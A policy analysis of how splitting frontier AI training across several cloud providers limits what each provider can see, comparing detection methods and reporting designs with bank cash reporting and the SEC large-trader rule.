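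The limit can apply across several sites, which matters for divided training. The rule adds up computing power at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If one operator serves a Chinese company with 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is about 16 million, which is over the limit. The interim definition in the 2023 order would have counted the two sites separately, at least on the strict reading.

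It isn't clear whether sites belonging to two different cloud companies can be "linked". A developer that copies a finished parameter file from one to the other has not obviously joined them into a unified whole, while one whose software continuously moves work between them comes closer to doing so. But each operator might not know about the other, and the licence requirement depends on knowledge. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster highlights the threshold and the way it adds up sites as subjects for the industry to raise.

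The rule doesn't create a reporting duty for training. The Bureau would learn from a licence application that a Chinese company wants computing power, but not which model it is for or how many operations the training will take. The rule doesn't cover American developers, or French and British ones unless their ultimate parents are in a restricted place.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would broaden the Bureau's powers by letting it regulate remote access directly instead of through the movement of chips. The bill was still going through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The think tank IAPS supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January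 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

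## What a single cloud provider can see

A cloud provider normally knows who its customer is, which chips the customer rents and for how long, and how much power and network traffic those chips use. It doesn't normally see the customer's code, data or model. The provider's records are enough to recognise most large pre-training runs, but they don't show how much training the same model has had at other providers. Splitting the training can hide a model from every provider only if its total compute is within a few multiples of the reporting threshold, and the largest models of 2026 are above that range.

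### What the records contain

Heim and colleagues worked out what cloud providers hold from privacy policies, public information and conversations with large and small companies.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, bank details, login addresses | Yes | Who the customer is |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
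| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the machines are working on one job |
| Traffic in and out of the data centre | Yes | Whether machines elsewhere might be involved |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers | A closer estimate of the operations performed |
| Code, training data, settings | No | Which model the customer is training, and on what |

The billing records are the hardest for a customer to distort, because it can't use chips it hasn't rented. A provider that measures how busy the chips are can replace the assumed 40% of peak speed with a measured figure. A provider without access to the software on the machines may have to estimate chip activity from power use, which doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Even a perfect count of operations gives only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, since the customer may have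 used some of the operations for other work.

Providers don't look at customers' code and data unless they need access to keep the machines running or the law requires it. Some chips, including the H100, have a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's owner can't read. A developer could in principle use this area to prove one fact about its training, such as the number of operations, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such techniques in commercial use.

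Network records give a provider some idea of what happens elsewhere. In the three-provider example, the developer moves its model from A to B. If the model has 1 trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, the file is 2 terabytes. A can see that 2 terabytes went to an address at B, but if the developer has encrypted the file, A can't tell whether it is a model, a backup or a collection of text.

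If A and B were working on the same stage at once, they would exchange data repeatedly, which should be easier to notice. Newer training methods greatly reduce this traffic. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that providers will find it hard to recognise such training unless they share information.

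### Telling training from serving users

Pre-training a very large model is a distinctive workload. Tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the outside world. The load on chips that serve users varies with demand, and those chips send out answers all day.

Several research groups have recently tested whether software can distinguish training from other workloads. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took routine readings such as temperature, power and memory use once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Taking these readings doesn't slow the customer's work. Their software correctly sorted 98.2% of the runs into training and everything else, but its accuracy was only 43% to 87% on the hardest unfamiliar workloads, some of which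 the researchers had disguised.

The software also misclassified about 3% of the other runs as training. Most jobs in a large cloud aren't training runs, so even this error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If a provider checked 1,000 jobs and 20 were training, it would get about 20 correct alarms and 30 false ones. Heim and colleagues had already warned that an error rate of 5% might be too high for a system that reports customers to a regulator.

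Rahman and Tajdari's experiments used at most eight chips at a time, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Larger runs may be easier to detect, since the software caught at least 99.6% of the training runs that used several chips. A bigger limitation is that the experiments used only NVIDIA chips, whereas Anthropic also trains on Amazon's and Google's.

Power measurements can distinguish types of workload without any readings from the chips themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current chips drew and used it to distinguish between training, running a finished model, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They tested this on language models new to their software.

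*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a cheaper method that uses a single power meter for a whole facility. In ordinary training, the chips compute at high power and then exchange corrections at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Software that looked for this cycle detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. But the data came from a simulation, and other work with a similar cycle also sets off the alarm.

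The simulation also assumed that one job took 90% of the power used for AI work, but real sites may be more mixed. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data centre where serving users gets priority and training jobs take whatever chips are left, and finds that this mix smooths total power demand. A single meter would probably reveal less about training at such a site.

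These methods all work much better for provider A, which does the pre-training, than for B or C. Reinforcement learning at B consists largely of generating attempts, which uses the chips in nearly the same way as answering users' questions. C only generates text, so it has no training to detect. It might notice that the text goes into storage rather than to users, but many ordinary customers also process text in bulk.

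The difference between training and running a model may also shrink as the two come to use similar computations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Numerical precision is already an unreliable way to tell them apart. People sometimes assume that training needs more precise numbers, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points to a large language model trained on 8-bit numbers. A better sign of training would be parameters that keep changing in a chip's memory, since running a finished model doesn't change them. The same report estimated that a way to monitor this was up to three years away.

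### What a customer did and what it could have done

Even if A is certain that its customer is pre-training a model, the bill gives only a rough idea of how many operations that took. On the H100 figures used earlier, with every provider's chips at 40% of their peak speed, the three bills look like this:

| Provider | Chip-hours billed | Operations performed | Most the chips could have performed |
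|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 million | 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| B | 35 million | 5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| C | 14 million | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

A rule based on what the customer did, with a threshold of 10^26, would flag none of the three, while a rule based on what the customer could have done would flag A and B. The January 2024 proposal uses the words "could result", which allow something like the second rule.

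The maximum in the last column depends on which peak speed the rule uses. At the H100's 8-bit speed, all three figures double and C's equals the threshold. The number of chip-hours billed also depends on the kind of work, because chips that generate text often spend more time waiting for memory than chips in pre-training do. If C's chips averaged 10% of their peak speed, C would bill 56 million chip-hours, the same as A, for a quarter of the operations.

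### False alarms

The capacity-based rule, like the broad reading of "could result", would cover many customers who aren't training a large model. Its threshold starts at about 28 million H100 chip-hours, which a chatbot company would reach by renting 3,200 H100s for a year.

The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Many of the other users are too small to reach 28 million chip-hours, but some won't be.

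The rule would give even less information about the biggest developers. Epoch AI puts the computing power of New Carlisle, an Amazon data centre for Anthropic, at about 700,000 H100s. At full speed, these could perform 10^26 operations, enough to trigger the rule, every 40 hours. This would happen whether Anthropic was training one model, testing a hundred ideas or answering customers, so Amazon would learn nothing that it didn't know when it signed the contract.

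Epoch AI compared spending at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took up a minority of each company's computing budget for research and development. So even a provider that knows its customer is a developer doing research should expect most of the chip-hours to have gone to something other than the final run.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also measure how fast a customer can compute. A developer needs about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. A reporting threshold set at that rate would exclude the chatbot company with 3,200 chips. It would flag A from the first day if the developer did its pre-training there in a month, because that takes about 77,000 chips. But it would miss B if the reinforcement learning took three months, because 16,000 chips would be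 enough.

The provider can also ask customers what their clusters are for. Heim and colleagues outline a process in which it first lists the few types of cluster it offers that could train a frontier model. It then questions anyone renting one, checks the answers against automated classification and follows up on doubtful cases. This should remove most of the false alarms, and seems much better than reporting every large lease. But if A asks only about its own machines, it will get a truthful answer about 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and still not learn about B.

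### The range in which no provider sees the threshold crossed

Assume now that each provider measures its own share accurately. Call the model's total X, the threshold T, and the fraction of the total at the busiest provider s. That provider's share is s × X. The model is over the threshold if X is more than T, and no single share is over it as long as s × X is no more than T. Both are true when:

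T < X ≤ T/s

In the example, A does 8/15 of the work, so the range runs from 10^26 to 1.9 × 10^26, and the model, at 1.5 × 10^26, falls inside it. If four providers had equal shares, the range would extend to 4 × 10^26. With a single provider, s is 1 and there is no range. Only the largest share matters, so adding small providers makes little difference. If a developer does 80% of its training at one provider and spreads the rest over ten others, the range ends at 1.25 × 10^26.

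If the example were ten times bigger, with the same proportions, the shares would be 8 × 10^26, 5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. Each provider would then see more than 10^26 operations on its own machines. C might still not recognize its share as part of training, because it would be generating text, but A would be very unlikely to miss the training run.

The capacity-based rule narrows the range but produces the false alarms. If the chips run at a fraction u of their peak speed, the busiest provider's maximum is s × X / u, and the range ends at u × T/s. When u is 40% and one provider has more than 40% of the work, that endpoint is below the threshold, so no range remains in the example. With four equal shares, the range still runs from 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^26.

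Heim and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that dividing training would rarely hide a model. If the threshold is slightly above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below the threshold. Few companies can supply computing on that scale. The argument holds if models grow tenfold from one generation to the next, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 probably used more in total once experiments are included.

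### How large today's models are

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most figures are estimates by outsiders. But on December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute Anthropic uses to train Claude models.

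The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about ten times higher. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. He also writes that this is 50 million times the 18 quintillion used for GPT-1, which is about 9 × 10^26.

The last column below gives the fraction of the work that a single provider could do without its own share passing 10^26.

| Model | Estimated operations | Source | Largest share that stays below 10^26 |
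|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | IT之家 | All of it |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | 67% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | 22% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 9 × 10^26 | Parekh | 11% |

An ordinary split of the largest models' training would therefore still leave at least one provider with 10^26 operations or more. To keep every share of GPT-6 Astra below that level, OpenAI would have had to divide the training almost evenly among nine or ten providers, which is unlikely because its contracts are so unequal in size.

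Most of this year's Claude models fall below the range. They don't reach the American threshold, so splitting their training between Amazon and Google hides nothing that must be reported by law. It isn't clear whether McCandlish's figures include synthetic data. If they don't, a model at 9 × 10^25 could be over the threshold and well inside the range once synthetic data is counted.

Claude Opus 4 is the only model in the table that might fall within the range, and its estimate is the weakest. Epoch AI labels the estimate "speculative" and thinks the model's training compute was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it may not have crossed the threshold. For some other models, Epoch AI works backwards from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models whose training compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could move a model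 from one end of the example's range to the other.

Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the frontier passes through the example's range in less than five months and the range for four equal shares in about ten. Models that fall in these ranges after that will come from developers slightly behind the leaders, or from developers like Anthropic that get more out of each operation.

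With the European threshold of 10^25, the example's range ends at 1.9 × 10^25, and the range for four equal shares ends at 4 × 10^25. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 models above that threshold, nearly all from 2025 or earlier. Nine of them are below 1.9 × 10^25, and 19 are no higher than 4 × 10^25. A split would therefore have mattered for many more models in Europe than at the top of the American table, though these figures don't show that any of the developers divided their training.

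The American range would also move down if lawmakers lowered the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic has proposed since June 2026. A Claude model that took 8 × 10^25 operations would then be reportable, and each of four equal shares would be twice the threshold. A model that took 3 × 10^25 would fall in the range, because its total would exceed the threshold while each of four equal shares would be below it.

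### Capacity leased through another cloud company

So far, "provider" has meant one company that owns the machines and bills the developer. But Microsoft rents some of its capacity from others, and in such cases the useful records are spread across several companies. The owner of the machines can measure power and traffic, while the company that rents them to the developer knows who the developer is and what it pays.

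Suppose A performs 6 × 10^25 of its 8 × 10^25 operations on machines leased from a smaller company, N, and B performs all of its 5 × 10^25 on machines also leased from N. N's machines have then performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations for one model, more than the American threshold. But N's customers are A and B, and unless they tell N whom they are serving, N has no reason to add the two figures.

A rule that made every company in the chain report would create the opposite problem by counting some operations twice. A, B and C would report 1.5 × 10^26 operations between them, and N would report 1.1 × 10^26 that are already included in that total. The reports would add up to 2.6 × 10^26.

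So a reporting rule has to specify which company in the chain is responsible. Heim and colleagues focus on the legal entity that owns and operates the data centres, which here would be N. For training split across providers, the company that signs the contract with the developer seems a better choice, because it can add up everything it supplies to that developer, whoever owns the machines. It would need N to pass on any measurements of how busy the chips were.

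The partners that manage data centres for Anthropic Direct are harder to classify because Anthropic may run most of the software itself. Some partners could know little more than a landlord would, such as how much power the building draws.

### Data centres run by the developer

Some developers are their own providers. Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, belongs to the company that makes Grok. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All of them except Oracle also train their own large models.

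Operations in the developer's own data centre don't appear in any outside company's records. The formula still works if s is the largest share at an outside provider. If the developer in the example did A's part itself, the largest outside share would be B's, at a third of the total, and the range in which no outside provider sees the threshold crossed would extend to 3 × 10^26 instead of 1.9 × 10^26. For a model trained entirely in-house, s is zero and the range has no upper end. Grok 3 and Grok 4 used far too much compute for a split to keep every provider's share below the threshold, but their developer trained them on its own machines, so no cloud provider could see the threshold crossed.

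Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a developer's own data centres, so that a company couldn't avoid them by calling its computing internal. That would close the legal gap, but the provider's records would be a poor check on the developer's report because both would come from the same company. A power meter outside the company's control, like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated, would be more independent. It could show an inspector that a building was probably being used for training, but not which model was being trained or how much of its training had happened elsewhere.

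## How partial reports could be joined

Someone has to collect the cloud providers' separate figures and add them up before anyone except the developer can know how many operations were used to train a model. No law in force in the United States or the European Union gives anyone that job. Researchers have proposed several ways to do it, which differ mainly in what information each party learns.

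| Design | What a government office learns | What the providers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Providers report large customers to one office | Each large customer's total across all the providers that report | Nothing new |
| Providers compare records with each other | Nothing, unless a provider reports a match | Which customers they share, and possibly how much those customers use elsewhere |
| The developer declares its suppliers and an office checks with them | The model's total and each supplier's share | That the office is checking one of their customers |

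Heim and colleagues point out that a single provider can fairly easily add up a customer's use across its own data centres, because it holds all the records. Several providers can't do this unless they pool their data. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, and suggests a government programme for sharing information between cloud companies.

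### Reports to one office

Seferis and Fist (2026) give the most detailed version of the central office in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They focus mainly on developers who split their training to avoid a rule, but the compute would be added up the same way if a developer split it for commercial reasons.

Each provider would check its customers' jobs against limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job over all three limits would count as training, and a job over only one or two as potential training. The suggested limit on total operations is about 10^24, a hundredth of the American threshold. Providers would report the large jobs under a customer identifier that is the same across providers. A central body would then add up each customer's jobs and flag for inspection any customer whose combined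 compute could produce a frontier model.

The design depends on the low limit. If providers reported only shares above 10^26 operations, the office would receive no reports about the three-provider model described earlier. At 10^24, all three providers report, since even C's share of 2 × 10^25 is 20 times the limit. The low limit also keeps unreported compute small. If a developer used ten other providers and each stayed just below 10^24, the office would miss at most 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

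Seferis and Fist rely on several assumptions:

- fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training
- providers can measure each job without looking at the customer's code or data
- providers can establish who their customers are
- providers may share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body
- a developer wants to finish its model within about 18 months.

They consider the power to share mainly a political and legal problem, because different countries would have to agree on a procedure. The number of providers may be a bigger problem than they suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic already have at least eight suppliers between them, though some may be too small for frontier training. Many more companies can host a job of 10^24 operations than one of 10^26, and all of them would have to report for the totals to be complete.

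Seferis and Fist go through the ways of dividing a training run and reason that their method would catch nearly all of them if their assumptions hold, but they didn't test it on real workloads. They acknowledge that the public datasets for classifying workloads don't represent frontier training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that work on customer checks isn't keeping up with training methods that need little communication between sites.

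The method would also produce many false alarms. It counts the operations that the chips could have performed at full speed, so 10^24 operations is only about 280,000 H100 chip-hours, or 390 chips for a month. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $560,000. Seferis and Fist would also set the speed limit so low that a developer staying below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the limit is about 1,000 H100s, so the chatbot company with 3,200 chips from the previous section would be due for an inspection. They accept the false alarms because they would rather inspect a harmless customer than miss a dangerous training run, and they expect few companies to be affected.

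A bigger problem is that the office would get a total for each customer, while the law sets its threshold for each model. A developer that trains two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each has a total of 1.2 × 10^26, but neither model is reportable. Experiments also add to the customer's total. Developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as training it, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). The office would have to ask developers which operations belonged to which model.

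The more recent *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that cloud providers report each large customer's total operations to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an approved auditor twice a year, with supporting billing and usage records. A provider that can't measure how busy its chips are would assume a standard figure. The reports would be used to check compliance with possible future limits on how much computing power foreign cloud companies may sell to non-American customers, so they wouldn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic. Twice-yearly reports would also be slow. A run of 10^26 operations can take a month, and if it ended in January, the Bureau might not learn of it until July.

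### Sharing between providers

Avellar and Grunewald think their audits would probably need a platform for providers to share information, since a customer can split its work among several providers. They compare the platform to the arrangements under which American banks tell each other about signs of fraud.

Egan and Heim included such sharing in their 2023 proposal for know-your-customer rules. American cloud providers would check the identity, owners and stated purpose of any customer, American or foreign, whose computing use exceeded a threshold. The threshold would be roughly the computing used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers would tell the government only about customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. They would also set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, so they could finish their checks before a customer crossed it.

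Egan and Heim expected few customers to be near the threshold, because most use either very little computing or far more. Splitting training across providers weakens that expectation. If the threshold were 10^26, A's share of the three-provider model would set off the 80% warning and B's the 50% warning, while C's would set off neither. If A and B compared their lists of warned customers, they would find the same developer on both, with a combined total above the threshold.

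Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Its basic form finds the matching names but doesn't add up the operations, so A and B would need another step to calculate the total.

The main objection to this design is that it may conflict with competition law. Google competes with Anthropic but also sells it computing power, and competes with Amazon for that business. Under a sharing scheme, Google might learn how much computing power Anthropic uses at Amazon. Egan and Heim acknowledge that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges. They reply that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They want similar guidance for computing,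 or protection written into law.

The comparison with cyber threats is limited because data about hackers has little commercial value to a rival provider, while data about what a customer buys from a competitor has a great deal. A central office avoids most of this problem, because each provider sends its figures to the government and doesn't see anyone else's.

### Declarations checked with the suppliers

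In the other approach, the developer would tell the office which providers it used for a model and how many operations it performed at each, and the office would ask those providers whether the figures were plausible. Heim and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2024, to use providers' records to validate developers' own reports.

Suppose the developer of the three-provider model declares 8 × 10^25 operations at provider A. A confirms that it billed 56 million chip-hours, which is consistent with the declaration if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. If the developer had declared only 4 × 10^25, the chips would have had to run at 20%, or spend half their time on other work. The office could then ask what the other work was.

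*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two stronger checks. Data centre operators could keep a register of the jobs on their machines, and a data centre that both sides trust could rerun part of a declared job to confirm that it took place. These checks are meant for treaties between countries that distrust each other, and are probably more than an ordinary reporting rule needs.

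Because the developer sorts its operations by model, this design avoids the problem of customer totals. It can also cover synthetic data, which C alone could not connect to the model. But if the developer leaves C out of its declaration, A and B have no reason to mention it, and the office would have to ask every other provider whether it had served the same developer. It would probably be best for developers to declare their shares and for providers to separately report customers above a low limit, so that the office can notice when a declaration omits a provider.

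All of these designs depend on honest providers. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a developer has an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reports, because both profit from fast progress. They cite Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic as examples. They suggest more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme.

### How banks report cash

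Since the 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The reports go to one agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and 327 law enforcement agencies can search its database directly. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, explains that a bank must combine all the cash that it knows one person has paid in during the day, at any of its branches, but doesn't have to find out what that person did at other banks. If a shop pays $8,000 into one bank and $5,000 into another on the same day, neither bank has to file a cash report.

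A central database doesn't solve the problem of partial knowledge by itself, because FinCEN can only join reports that banks have filed. The system also has only one threshold, the one at which banks must report. Seferis and Fist's design is better in this respect, because cloud providers would report at a hundredth of the total compute that matters.

However, a low limit produces many reports. Financial institutions filed 20.5 million cash reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main portal to open only about 5.4% of the 167 million reports from the previous ten years. The cash reporting limit has been $10,000 since 1972. If it had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports. The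 Treasury is now considering higher limits, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

A fixed limit of 10^24 operations would age in the same way. As computing gets cheaper, more and more ordinary customers would exceed it.

A report may be useful later even if nobody reads it when it is filed. The IRS, the American tax agency, says that the main subjects of nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year had cash reports on file. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a bank filing of any kind. Cash reports therefore seem to help more with investigating existing suspects than with finding new ones. An AI office might likewise use the providers' reports mostly to check developers it already knows.

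The banks' experience also suggests that the rules for adding up amounts need to be very clear. GAO found that some banks record who is handing over cash for amounts of $500 or more, while others do so only above $10,000, because they interpret the same requirement differently. Cloud providers would have similar doubts about subsidiaries and resellers. Enforcement matters too. Egan and Heim note that few banks complied with the reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

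FinCEN receives reports on millions of people and businesses, while so few developers are capable of a 10^26-operation run that an AI office could contact each one directly. Compute is harder to add up than cash, however. Cash deposits of $8,000 and $5,000 total $13,000 whatever the money was for, but 8 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations should be added together only if they went into the same model.

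### One number for a large trader

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes investors who trade through several brokers add up their own trades. Its Rule 13h-1 applies to a trader's total through one or more brokers, as Bloomberg Law's *New Rule 13h-1* explains. A trader must register if that total reaches 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, according to Firstrade's *Large Trader Reporting Requirement*.

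The SEC gives each registered trader a 13-character number. The trader must give this number to every broker that trades for it and say which accounts it covers. Brokers keep records of the trader's transactions and send information to the SEC on request, according to Global Relay's *SEC Rule 13h-1*. The SEC can then combine one trader's activity at five brokers without any broker needing to know about the other four. The rule is still in force, and Daniel (2026), in *The Large Trader Rule*, notes that traders who fail to register can face penalties.

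In a similar system for AI, a developer planning a model near the threshold could apply for a number and give it to A, B and C, which would keep their records for that work under it. This would fill a gap in the January 2024 proposal for cloud providers, which had no shared name or number for a model on its forms. The securities rule also requires affiliates that register separately to name their ultimate parent company, so the SEC can see that they belong together. If a developer rents computing power through subsidiaries, each subsidiary could do the same.

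But the number would have to identify the model, not just the company, because the threshold applies to the model. If C generates text that the developer uses in three models, C's operations would need three numbers, and the developer may not know all three when C does the work.

The securities rule also has the advantage of exact figures, because brokers record the size and price of every trade, whereas providers and developers have to estimate operations. A trader that doesn't register has no identification number to give its brokers. Similarly, a developer that wrongly calculated its total as 9 × 10^25 operations would have no number to give its providers, unless the rule made developers apply for one well below the threshold.

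### Secrecy, cost and customers abroad

A customer's compute total can reveal trade secrets, such as roughly how large its next model will be and when training started. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report coded identifiers instead of company names. This would give small customers some protection, but so few companies use 5 × 10^25 operations in a few months that anyone reading the report could guess which company it was. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would reveal much less, but it wouldn't help with divided training, because a provider that handles an ordinary share would have no grounds for suspicion.

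*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a think tank's objection that customer checks at cloud companies conflict with privacy rules. The objection is strong against a rule covering every cloud account but weaker against one that starts at 10^24 operations, since nearly all customers of that size are companies and a compute total contains no information about their users.

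**Customers abroad.** Reporting European customers to the US government could conflict with privacy law, since the European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on moving personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers report instead to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, possibly on condition that the two governments share some information. This could work well for split training because, if other countries joined, every provider serving a French developer would report to the French government, and one office would have the figures for each provider's share of the training.

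The scheme would still miss providers in countries that don't take part. The securities rule has the same weakness. Foreign traders must register, but only brokers registered in the United States must keep and report the records, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Heim and colleagues discuss making access to advanced chips depend on joining the scheme, though they warn that this could hurt the American chip industry.

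**Cost.** Avellar and Grunewald say that the Bureau of Industry and Security lacks the money and technology to enforce its existing rules, and that the $450 million requested for 2027 wouldn't fully solve this. They propose that private auditors approved by the Bureau do much of the checking, but no approval system exists yet. Banking's spending on compliance overstates what joining compute reports would cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022, but that covers thousands of institutions and far more than cash reports. Even if cloud providers sent 2,000 reports a year, that would be about one for every 10,000 cash reports. The expensive part would be working out which of a developer's operations went into which model.

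An office that joined all the reports would hold a list of who is training the largest models, where and on what scale. Foreign intelligence services and competitors would want that list. The Treasury's experience with a database of company owners isn't encouraging. The department began collecting the information in 2024 and was still developing policies to prevent unauthorised use in June 2026, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026).

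That database has also become much less useful for identifying customers. Egan and Heim had hoped it would help show who was behind shell companies, but a March 2025 rule exempted about 99% of the businesses that had previously had to report, according to GAO. Cloud providers would now have to do more of that checking themselves.

The office could reduce the damage from a theft by collecting less. Under the securities rule, brokers keep the detailed records until the SEC asks for them. The AI office could likewise hold only the identifiers and totals, and leave the bills and technical logs with the providers. A thief would still learn how much computing each developer was using, but not how its clusters were arranged or where it kept its parameters.

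## Do developers' reports make the providers' partial view irrelevant?

If every developer had to report its total training compute, and did so accurately, each cloud provider's partial view would matter much less, because the developer's report would cover every supplier. This argument largely held for big American developers under the 2023 executive order. It doesn't hold for foreign developers, whom the September 2024 proposal left out, or for anyone in the United States today, because no federal rule requires the report.

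The argument has four premises:

1. The developer knows the model's total compute.
2. The law requires that developer to report it.
3. The developer reports truthfully and on time.
4. The government needs nothing that only cloud providers can tell it.

### How well each premise holds

A developer is in a good position to know its total training compute. It chose the number of parameters and training tokens, its software runs on every rented chip, and it receives every invoice. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives the same result however many providers supply the chips.

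The calculation has become harder, though. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of total training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. A developer that counted only pre-training would then have missed at most a tenth of the total. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and later training, which regulatory frameworks often leave out. For the three-provider model described earlier, counting only pre-training would miss 7 × 10^25 of the 1.5 × 10^26 operations, or nearly half. Different teams may run these stages on different clouds, so someone has to collect the figures and decide which ones count toward the model's total.

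Cloud providers can't do that any better. Provider C, which generated the synthetic data, doesn't know which model the text was for. So the first premise mostly holds, except when a developer buys text and the seller won't say how much computation went into it.

The second premise depends on the law at the time. In its favour, few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so a fairly simple rule can cover nearly all of them. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written after the veto of California's SB 1047, describes the basic aim of the 2023 order as getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the federal government. The government could identify those four companies without a cloud provider's help.

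Every law so far has left some developers out. Lawmakers could argue for extending the duty to them, since that is simpler than building a second reporting system for cloud companies. This would work well for a start-up in California but less well for a developer abroad, which an American agency may be unable to inspect or fine. The agency can at least reach the American company that rents out the chips.

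A leading developer has little to gain from lying in a report if an honest one would only bring a list of questions from an agency. Many of its employees could contradict a false figure, and knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. Hyperdimensional also expresses little concern about the leading companies hiding their computing; its concern is what some other actor might do. Heim and colleagues, however, write that self-reporting may not always be reliable, because companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

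The strength of those incentives depends on what happens after a developer reports. They were weak under the 2023 order, which required developers to report information but did not limit training. They would be much stronger under a law that let the government delay or block a training run. A truthful developer can also report late, as the quarterly notices in the September 2024 proposal would sometimes have allowed.

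A developer has its own copy of nearly everything a provider knows about the developer's training, including the contracts and invoices, and it usually has better measurements of how busy the chips were. An agency that can demand records can get all of this from the developer. But the developer can't independently confirm its own report, so an agency that receives a true report still doesn't know that it is true. The provider's own billing records are better evidence than the developer's copy of them.

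A defender of the argument could say that this calls for occasional questions to providers, not routine reports. Under the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department could have asked Amazon about a particular customer whenever it had doubts. This seems right for developers the agency already knows, but the agency can't ask about one it has never heard of.

### Discovering developers and checking them

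Provider reports could therefore help a government find unknown developers or check the figures of developers it already knows about. Splitting training across several providers mainly makes it harder to find the unknown ones.

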